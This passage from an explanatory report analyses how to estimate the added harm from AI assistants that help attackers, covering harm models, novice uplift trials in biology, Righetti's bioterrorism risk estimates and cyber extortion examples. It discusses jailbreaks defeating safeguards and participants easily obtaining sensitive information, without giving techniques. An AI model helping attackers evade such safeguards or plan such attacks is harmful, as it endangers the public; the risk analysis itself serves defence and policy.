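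The clearest gap in the fourth assumption is that it leaves out the damage done by each successful attack. If help from the assistant doubled the deaths from a successful attack, marginal risk in the example would again be 22. If it doubled both the deaths and the number of attackers, marginal risk would be 54, as high as after the new jailbreak, even though the safeguards worked exactly as they did in the test. The assumption can also make a safeguard look less useful than it is. The ban test converts the loss of an account into lost time, but a report to the police might end an attempt altogether.

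The average toll can be the same whether or not the attempts are independent. In the example with working safeguards, each of the four attempts has a 0.8% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year, and almost always only one would. If they all depend on the same jailbreak and succeed or fail together, there is a 0.8% chance of 2,000 deaths. The expected toll is 16 deaths in both cases. Dependence raises the average when one attacker's success makes the next one more likely, for instance because the first attacker publishes a working method.

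The fifth assumption could reverse the verdict, because real attackers who give up on the assistant can still attempt the attack by other means. The 16 deaths counted for the safeguarded assistant all come from the 10% of attackers who persist with it. If the other 90% went back to their old methods and succeeded at the old rate of 0.5%, they would cause 9 more deaths. The total would then be 25 and the marginal risk 15, above the ceiling of 10. But if only the most persistent attackers can succeed without the assistant, those 9 deaths would not occur and the assistant would pass.

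The equations can make an assistant appear to prevent deaths. If safeguards were so strong that only 2% of attackers persisted, the calculation would give 3.2 deaths a year, fewer than the 10 expected if the assistant did not exist. An analyst can prevent this by never letting the chance of success with the assistant fall below the chance without it.

The sixth assumption affects how the developer tests its repairs. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that blocks newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, the developer also makes repairs after every three answers a tester obtains, because experts judge that a novice cannot use more than three in a day. If attackers could use 100 answers at once, they could ask the assistant all their questions on the day they found a jailbreak and avoid most of the delay measured in the test.

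### Where the calculation breaks down

Clymer and colleagues call their harm model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but advise caution wherever a decision is sensitive to the model's details. The invented example is very sensitive to such details, since plausible changes to one assumption moved marginal risk across the ceiling.

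Using cautious values for every input is a poor solution because the inputs are multiplied together, which compounds the overestimates. If, to be safe, an analyst doubles the number of attempts, the deaths per success, the share of attackers who persist and the success rate, the estimate for the safeguarded assistant rises sixteenfold, from 16 deaths to 256. Clymer and colleagues worry that such evaluations would be "crying wolf" and would needlessly burden companies.

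The method suits slow attacks that need many answers. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, a single lapse in the safeguards may give an attacker all of them, leaving little delay to measure. If an attack takes days rather than months, the developer cannot repair the safeguards in time, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. The two-week minimum for an attempt would also exclude many such attacks from the estimate.

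Harms that attackers can cause by many routes are also difficult to assess, because no set of test requests can represent every route. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers cannot get help with that task, they probably cannot get help with the rest of the category.

Even a good estimate covers only novices following one route. The developer has to argue separately that the assistant could not raise risk above the ceiling in any other way, such as by helping skilled groups. In the example safety case, that argument depends on how experts interpret capability tests.

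### Choices in setting a ceiling

A regulator using such a calculation would have to decide what to count. Koessler and colleagues mention deaths, economic damage and societal disruption as possible units. Murray and colleagues use dollars a year, which suits ransomware and fraud, but covering deadly attacks would require putting a dollar value on life. A yearly average also doesn't show how large individual events are. Ten expected deaths a year could mean ten separate killings or a 2% chance of an attack that kills 500 people. A regulator that considers the single large attack worse would also need to limit the probability of events above a certain size.

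The ceiling is a political judgement that no harm model can supply. Clymer and colleagues convert the qualitative risk levels in a company's own policy into numbers, but those policies contain little that can be converted. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded companies on whether they define tolerable risk in terms outsiders can verify, every company scored below 25%. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers at least identify "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which they define as anything more than detectable. This would work poorly as a ceiling, because a developer with cruder measurements would detect less and could therefore add more harm. Koessler and colleagues keep benefits out of the risk estimate but treat them as the key consideration in choosing how much risk to accept. On that view, a regulator might reasonably allow more expected deaths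 from a very useful assistant than from a trivial one.

In the invented case, the result depends on whether the ceiling applies to total or marginal risk. With a limit of 10 deaths, the safeguarded assistant passes if only the 6 deaths it adds are counted, but fails if the total of 16 is counted. A marginal limit needs a fixed baseline. Murray and colleagues estimated theirs mostly from statistics that predate widespread use of AI by criminals. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some developers instead compare a model with their own previous one. Harm can then build up across releases, a pattern known as the "boiling frog" dynamic. Five releases in a row could each add 9 deaths a year and pass a limit of 10, while together adding 45.

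The harm figures for individual assistants can be added together only if the assistants help different attackers or make different attacks possible. For example, suppose ten identical assistants with identical safeguards face the same four attackers, each of whom needs only one assistant, and together the ten add 6 deaths a year. Each assistant adds 6 deaths compared with a world with no assistants, which gives a false total of 60, but none compared with a world that already has the other nine. An industry-wide ceiling would need one calculation for all the assistants together, in which attackers can switch to whichever is easiest to break. If the new jailbreak worked on just one of the ten, the toll would rise to 64 deaths, however well the other nine held up.

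The regulator must also choose which point in an uncertain estimate to compare with the ceiling. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that an assistant adds 2 deaths a year and a 10% chance that it adds 42. The mean is 6, which is under a ceiling of 10, but the assistant would fail a rule that required 95% confidence of staying under the ceiling. Murray and colleagues found a similar skew in human experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few very bad possibilities largely determined it. Using an upper bound guards against such possibilities, but it also penalizes developers for uncertainty they may be unable to reduce.

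A mean can also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. In two of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was lower with current AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates and so cut off the worst outcomes. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk from AI than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger. A gap that wide could make whether an assistant meets the ceiling depend on the choice of estimator. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

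## Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

The conclusion in the invented example depended heavily on novices' success rates with and without the assistant, which a real developer would have to estimate. Four kinds of evidence can help, and each supplies different terms of the harm model.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | Terms it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | How often people complete a task with and without the model | p_none and p_pre for that task; Q, from chat logs |
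| Expert-graded plans | How likely specialists think a written plan is to work | Rough values of p_none and p_pre for a whole attack |
| Benchmark | How many test questions the model gets right | None directly; a rise in scores warns that p_pre may have risen |
| Observed misuse | What real attackers tried and what happened | a, D and p_none |

Records of real attacks are the most direct evidence, but few exist for the gravest harms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) takes its historical success rates from databases of past cases. One database lists 89 plots with an apparent intent to release a biological agent. The plotters used the agent in 23 of them, and no case had 100 or more casualties. Such frequencies can inform p_none, but they reveal little about p_pre. Homeland Security Newswire's *The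 Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project or releasing a pathogen. Cyberattacks are far more common, but a log of a criminal using a model isn't enough to determine whether the attack would have failed without it, because that comparison requires a control group.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial so far of novices in a real laboratory. Sentinel Bio funded the trial along with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that gave input on the design but had no authority over it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician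 randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to learn to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a simple virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

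Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but even that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. After adjusting for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures.

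People in the trial's AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which is a rough guide to Q, the number of requests an unhindered attacker would make. A real attacker might work longer than four hours a day, though.

### What a null result allows a regulator to conclude

The trial did not find a significant advantage for AI on its main measure, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A regulator cannot treat the result as proof that AI provides no uplift.

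The result makes some larger effects unlikely. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 10 percentage points in favor of the internet group to about 7 points in favor of the AI group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

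Whether 7 points is reassuring depends on the threshold. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025) defines one partly as a trial result. It is met if AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Righetti, who later co-authored the Active Site study, estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%).

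A regulator using the 10-point threshold could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models had not reached it for novices like these, since the virus in the trial was simpler than influenza. If the rule instead forbade any model that doubled novices' success rate, the regulator could not tell from the trial whether the models broke it, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling.

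The conclusion also holds only for those models and that laboratory. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a lab, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. An analysis of the chat transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, a US think tank, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice. The low success rates may also reflect the novices' lack of manual skills, which a chatbot cannot teach. If wrong advice held the novices back as much as lack of skill did, more accurate models could quickly make the result out of date.

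Trials can take longer than the gap between model releases. Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. This would work only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out open-weight models.

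### Trials on paper and on screen

The measured benefit of AI is much larger when novices work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and the training-data supplier Scale AI, in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets where the two groups could be compared.

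Both studies used AI models from mid-2025, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 probably reflects the tasks more than the models. A harm model for a laboratory attack should not treat the larger figure as an increase in the chance of success, because it measures correct answers, which still have to work in practice.

The AI models often did better alone than with a novice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. Some of the difference is because the novices used older models. Still, novices could get more help from the same model by learning to use it better, so a trial can underestimate what attackers will be able to do a year later.

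Expert-graded plans cover more of an attack than most laboratory trials can. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group worked without an AI model, another had access to it from the start, and a third wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with its help the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

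To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The standard is demanding, because a model that greatly helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would fail it.

The graders' probabilities are more useful for comparing groups than as estimates of p_pre. For chemical plans written with the model, technical experts put the average chances of releasing the agent and of causing mass casualties both at 11%, which implies that nearly every release would cause mass casualties. Yet in the historical data that Gupta and colleagues cite, only 11 of 214 chemical releases caused 100 or more casualties. Many of those attackers may have aimed for fewer casualties, but the difference is large enough to make the graders' figures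 doubtful as forecasts.

Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons acquisition plans was much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, using either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Gupta and colleagues list the gains as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. In groups this small, one or two unusually good participants could change the ratio considerably. Even so, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined.

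### Evidence on the models of 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from developers. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April. One covered virology protocols and the other catastrophic biological scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that virology participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. None of them produced a complete protocol. Participants made more errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so differences of about one error may be noise.

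By June, Anthropic was mainly uncertain about skilled attackers rather than novices. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Trials with novices cannot test that. Righetti points out in the METR post that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the decision on the later Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants and have outsiders assess the risk.

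The evidence on cyberattacks consists largely of benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, but this does not show how much either model would help a particular criminal. Benchmarks may be a better proxy here than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) instead studies novices learning capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises where players look for a planted weakness, usually with no defender trying to stop them. Faster progress on these exercises would be weak evidence about p_pre for an attack on a defended company.

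### The moving baseline

Every uplift figure depends on what the control group may use. Suppose a new model gives novices a 12% chance of completing some task. The chances with other tools are invented too:

| Comparison | Chance of success | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 4% | 8 points |
| The developer's previous model | 9% | 3 points |
| The best rival model | 11% | 1 point |

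If the rival then releases a model that also gives novices a 12% chance, the uplift over rivals falls from one percentage point to zero, even though the developer's model has not changed. Its uplift over search engines stays the same.

Early sceptics argued that chatbots added little to what search engines already offered. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer and searching for the pieces. A trial with an internet-only group can test that claim because it measures what people find rather than what is available.

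An internet without AI is becoming an unrealistic baseline. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues had their control group avoid them. Both trials let participants in the AI group use several companies' models, so they measured the combined effect of AI. That is useful for setting an industry-wide ceiling but not for estimating how much any one model adds.

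Developers often use newer models as baselines. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tests but only modestly above Mythos Preview, so the choice of baseline determines whether the increase looks large or small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. As with comparisons to rivals, this is reassuring only if attackers can get the stronger model's help just as easily, and they may not be able to if access to it is restricted.

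### From uplift on one task to expected harm

An attack has many steps, so even a reliable uplift figure for one task does not directly give the increase in harm. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing them all is less than 1%. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would double, but only to about 1.6%.

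That doubling assumes the steps are independent. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 would-be attackers can plan an attack, but only 20 can do the laboratory work, and all 20 can also plan. If AI increased the number who can plan to 400, still only 20 could do both, so the fourfold gain in planning would add no harm.

Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, which far fewer people completed. The gain on the easier task did not raise the number of people who finished the sequence.

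Forecasters also expect harm to rise less than uplift does. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk. This may be partly because the estimate included laboratory accidents, which novices' skills would hardly affect.

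Righetti calculates that a model that crosses his threshold would increase the number of people able to carry out the attack elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he expects to attempt an attack less often than trained biologists do.

Estimates of how much a model helps an attacker also have to account for safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers, and Anthropic removed the safeguards for its acquisition trial, so both measured something close to p_pre. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. This is some evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 were easy to get past, although the participants were answering test questions rather than planning an attack.

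A trial with safeguards on measures the model and its defences together, so a new jailbreak can make the result obsolete. Running the trial with safeguards off avoids this problem, but the developer then has to combine the result with a separate measure of how difficult the safeguards are to evade.

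## Attackers and obstacles outside the model

Uplift measures how much a model would help someone already attempting an attack. Expected harm also depends on how many people try and on what stops them besides the model's safeguards. Righetti's report for the research nonprofit GovAI estimates both for one kind of attack, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The estimate leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests reading it as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

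### Six parameters and three groups

Righetti multiplies six quantities, A × L × O × R × E × D, to get expected deaths per year:

- A is the number of people with enough money to equip a laboratory.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with nobody trying to stop them.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.
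- R is the share of capable people who try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. He then changes the inputs to describe a world in which AI has crossed the two thresholds mentioned earlier, for help in the laboratory and for help with planning. Arrows in the table mark the changed inputs.

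| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Attacks per million capable people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
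| Expected attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0003 → 0.010 |

The last row adds up to about one attack every 130 years today and one every 18 years with AI. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Biologists with PhDs account for three quarters of the expected attacks today but only a fifth in the AI scenario.

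The practical-obstacles row corrects Righetti's summary table, which labels the figures as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The body of his report uses the same kind of figure as a success rate, taking 65% of 33,000 biologists to get 22,000 who could carry out an attack. If the figures were failure rates, the AI scenario would have about 3 million capable people rather than the 981,000 he reports. For people without a PhD, his report gives 26%, 33% and 50% in different places. The table here uses 26% because it comes closest to his totals.

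### The published results and the reviewers' estimates

Eleven reviewers made their own estimates with the same six parameters. Six were experts in fields such as biosecurity and terrorism, and five were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The figures below are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Righetti | All reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4) | 0.1% (0.01–1) | 0.2% (0.01–1) |
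| Yearly chance with AI | 1.0% (0.15–13) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3) |
| Expected deaths per year today | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the similar medians are weak confirmation. The individual answers varied far more than the medians, and some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The medians also lead to very different estimates of the added harm, with 12,000 deaths a year on Righetti's figures and only 2,000 on the six experts'. A ceiling of 5,000 additional deaths would be exceeded only on Righetti's figures.

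The disagreement would hardly matter if the ceiling were as low as the 10 deaths in the earlier example. Even the bottom of Righetti's range rises by about 1,000 deaths a year, so an unprotected model that crossed both thresholds would almost certainly exceed that ceiling.

His results are medians of 100,000 simulations, each drawing every input from a wide range, so multiplying the point values does not reproduce them exactly. The mismatch is largest for deaths. With his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the point values give about 28,000 deaths a year with AI, twice the published figure.

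The choice between median and mean matters for a residual-harm target because expected harm is a mean, which gives full weight to rare but enormous epidemics. Righetti assumes a lognormal distribution, which is skewed, for many of his inputs. If his simulated totals are also roughly lognormal, his ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year today and nearly 60,000 with AI. A developer could therefore appear to meet a ceiling on expected harm by reporting the median.

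### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

A laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the AI scenario, the rise in graduates' success from 1% to 11%. With that change alone, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be 0.47%, based on the point values. The rest of the rise to 1.1%, about two thirds of the total increase, comes from indirect effects that Righetti adds by judgement and that the trial would not test. He assumes that AI would also double the biologists' success rate and raise that of people without a science degree. He also doubles the rate at which people without a PhD attempt an attack, since more might try if they expected to succeed. Some reviewers thought that raising the rate of attempts was too speculative.

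The second threshold, help with planning, does not change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that its effect on practical obstacles would be roughly offset by the lower average ability of people who can do the laboratory work only with AI, compared with those who can do it already. He may be right, but the estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If planning help instead doubled the 26% success rate, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 2%.

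He also considers a third capability, finding a virus that judges think could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. This adds nobody to the 981,000 capable people and raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because he assumes that the average epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. A limit on the probability of an epidemic would miss most of the increase in expected deaths.

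### The obstacles

Manual skill is probably the greatest obstacle for people without a PhD, though the experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a PhD biologist would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Written instructions often fail the first time in a new laboratory, and a novice may not notice the failure or know what caused it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons in the 1990s and turned to sarin gas instead. Righetti cautions against relying too much on such old cases, because laboratory techniques have since become simpler.

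Attackers also tend to lack patience. Righetti estimates from terrorist case studies and a survey that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who work on an attack for one month, 32% continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. He compared these rates with data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though the comparison is loose.

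His estimate can supply the harm model's f(t), the time that different attackers are willing to invest. The same delay deters a larger share of attackers from a short task than from a long one. If safeguards add three months to a three-month task, about half of the attackers who would have finished will give up. Adding three months to a year-long task deters only about a fifth. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many attackers would persist long enough to finish, even if the work became no more likely to succeed.

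Some people who have the skill will fail to obtain the materials or will be detected. Many DNA suppliers screen orders, mostly voluntarily, and the police may notice the preparations. Righetti considers these obstacles smaller than those in the laboratory. In one database, individuals who tried to obtain a biological agent succeeded in 10 of 48 cases, or 21%. He also treats the practical work as four difficult steps with a 30% failure rate each, which gives a 24% chance of completing them all. But people who can make a virus are probably more capable than average at other tasks too, so their chances should be higher. Ignoring this would make the product of L and O too low.

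A virus that an attacker has made and released may still fail to spread. Righetti puts the chance that any known design could cause an epidemic at about 40%, the chance that the attacker picks such a design at 50%, and the chance that it then takes off at 80%. The product is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. The forecasters he consulted split into two groups over whether a suitable design exists, so an average of their answers would represent neither.

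### How many people want to attack

The rate of attempts is the hardest input to estimate, because most failed or abandoned plots never become public. Public records show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people intending such acts is over ten a year, more than 30 times the recorded rate.

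Attack rates can also change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and half involved people inspired by a group they had no contact with. Heavy publicity for AI-assisted attacks could have a similar effect. So far, the evidence from publicity about disease is mildly reassuring, since COVID-19 does not appear to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

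Righetti bases his rates partly on comparisons with other rare crimes, and one comparison appears to contain an error. The main text of his report puts plots to assassinate a US president at 32 per 400 million people per year, or about 0.1 per million, but the appendix puts them at 1 per 400 million. The appendix must be right, because 32 plots since the Second World War, among an average of 175 million adults, is about 1 per 400 million a year. That is 0.0025 per million, slightly below Righetti's range for graduates (0.003 to 0.3).

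This correction suggests a number below his central estimate of 0.03, but it does not invalidate that estimate, which also draws on past attempts to obtain biological weapons and on experts' forecasts. A lower number would reduce expected deaths in proportion. If every group's rate were a third as high, the point values would give about 0.4% a year with AI rather than 1.1%.

### Why removing one obstacle may matter little

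If AI removed every practical obstacle for science and engineering graduates but gave them no help in the laboratory, their success rate on the practical steps would rise from 26% to 100%. Their expected attacks would almost quadruple, from 0.0016 to 0.006 a year. That is still only about one attack every 170 years, because 99% of them could not make the virus.

If a share s of people already get past an obstacle, removing it can multiply the number of successful attacks by at most 1/s. 67% of biologists with PhDs can already overcome the practical obstacles, so removing those obstacles would increase their successful attacks by at most 50%.

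Removing two obstacles can have a much larger effect than removing either alone, because the increases multiply. In Righetti's simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their rate of attempts to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. A regulator that tested each capability separately, with everything else at today's values, would miss most of this risk.

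The same arithmetic makes defences outside the model valuable. Halving the share of attackers who get past any one obstacle halves the expected harm, provided the obstacles are independent and attackers do not change their plans. Better screening of DNA orders could therefore reduce harm as much as better safeguards on the model. Of the two targets, only the residual-harm target would count that reduction.

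### Obstacles to cybercrime

A criminal can attack many companies in a year from the same desk and may lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. The criminal's obstacles include security updates, monitoring by the victim, the difficulty of collecting a ransom, and arrest. An AI agent might help the criminal overcome several of these.

Suppose 500 extortion gangs each break into 40 companies a year but have only enough people to negotiate with 10. Each completed extortion causes $200,000 of damage. The numbers are invented.

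| What AI changes | Extortions per gang | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | $1 billion |
| Doubles break-ins to 80 | 10 | $1 billion |
| Removes the limit on negotiations | 40 | $4 billion |
| Does both | 80 | $8 billion |

The number of extortions equals the number of break-ins or the number of victims the gangs can negotiate with, whichever is smaller. In this example negotiation is the limit, so doubling the break-ins adds no extortions until the gangs can handle more victims, although real gangs might use the extra choice to pick richer ones. Multiplying success rates, as Righetti does, would make every improvement in break-ins look harmful.

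Safeguards can be similarly ineffective. If they cut break-ins from 80 to 40 but the gangs could negotiate with only 10 victims either way, they would prevent no damage. In a test, the safeguards would block half the attacks, but they would lower residual harm only if they also kept AI from handling the negotiations.

The average is easier to estimate for extortion, which has many attackers, than for a lone epidemic attack, because thousands of extortions leave records every year. But companies conceal some attacks, and last year's figures may be a poor guide if AI changes several steps of an attack at once.

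### What experts expect defences to achieve

Righetti's figures describe the risk before developers add safeguards. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) is the most direct source for an estimate of the risk that remains afterward. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters to predict the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%.

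The experts then gave estimates for various AI capabilities. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems, the median rose to 1.5%. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% with both model safeguards and DNA screening in place. The experts were to assume that companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, and that suppliers in major economies had to screen both their customers and their orders.

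The two measures together cut the added risk by about nine tenths, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. The same proportional reduction would bring Righetti's 12,000 additional deaths a year down to about 1,300. This is only a rough indication, because Righetti includes smaller epidemics and counts only those that lone attackers cause deliberately. The Forecasting Research Institute counted any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, which could include laboratory accidents. The 0.4% figure also assumes both measures are in place, so it doesn't show that a developer's safeguards alone would achieve the whole reduction.

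The similarity between the two studies' figures is not independent confirmation either, because Righetti estimated several of his inputs from answers to the same survey and recruited his five superforecasters from its participants.

Most survey participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, that would put the yearly risk at 1.5%. But the experts may have overestimated what the test implies. The Active Site trial's null result suggests that a model can answer virologists' questions well without supplying the skills that novices lack.

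### Attackers who choose and adapt

The calculations so far treat the rate and type of attack as fixed inputs. Terrorism researchers have long debated whether that is reasonable. Righetti points to the National Academies' 2008 review of the US government's bioterrorism risk assessment and a 2011 paper by Brown and Cox, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*. Unlike a storm, an attacker may respond to defenses by looking for an unprotected target.

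In a hypothetical example, 90 attackers a year choose one route to a kind of harm, where each has a 10% chance of success, and 10 choose a second route to the same kind of harm, where each has an 8% chance. The expected total is 9.8 successful attacks a year. A developer then adds safeguards that cut the chance of success on the first route to 1%. If nobody changes route, the expected total falls to 1.7, a reduction of 83%. If everyone on the first route moves to the second, it falls only to 8, a reduction of 18%.

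The calculation overstates the benefit of the safeguards because it assumes attackers would make the same choices as before the safeguards existed. A test of safeguards on the first route would have the same problem, showing a large improvement while most of the harm moved elsewhere.

Those who still model such attacks can include attackers' choice of route in the calculation. In the example, residual harm lies between 1.7 and 8 successful attacks, and a cautious regulator could require the developer to meet the ceiling even at 8. The regulator would then not need to predict how many attackers will switch routes. But 8 is the worst case only for the routes the analyst has thought of.

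Assuming that every attacker finds the best route may also be too pessimistic. Righetti cites research finding that lone attackers tend to choose simple plots and often reveal their plans. In one study 26% disclosed specific intentions, and in another 76% leaked some information. People who make such mistakes are unlikely to compare every available AI model and method, although the few attackers who do may cause most of the harm.

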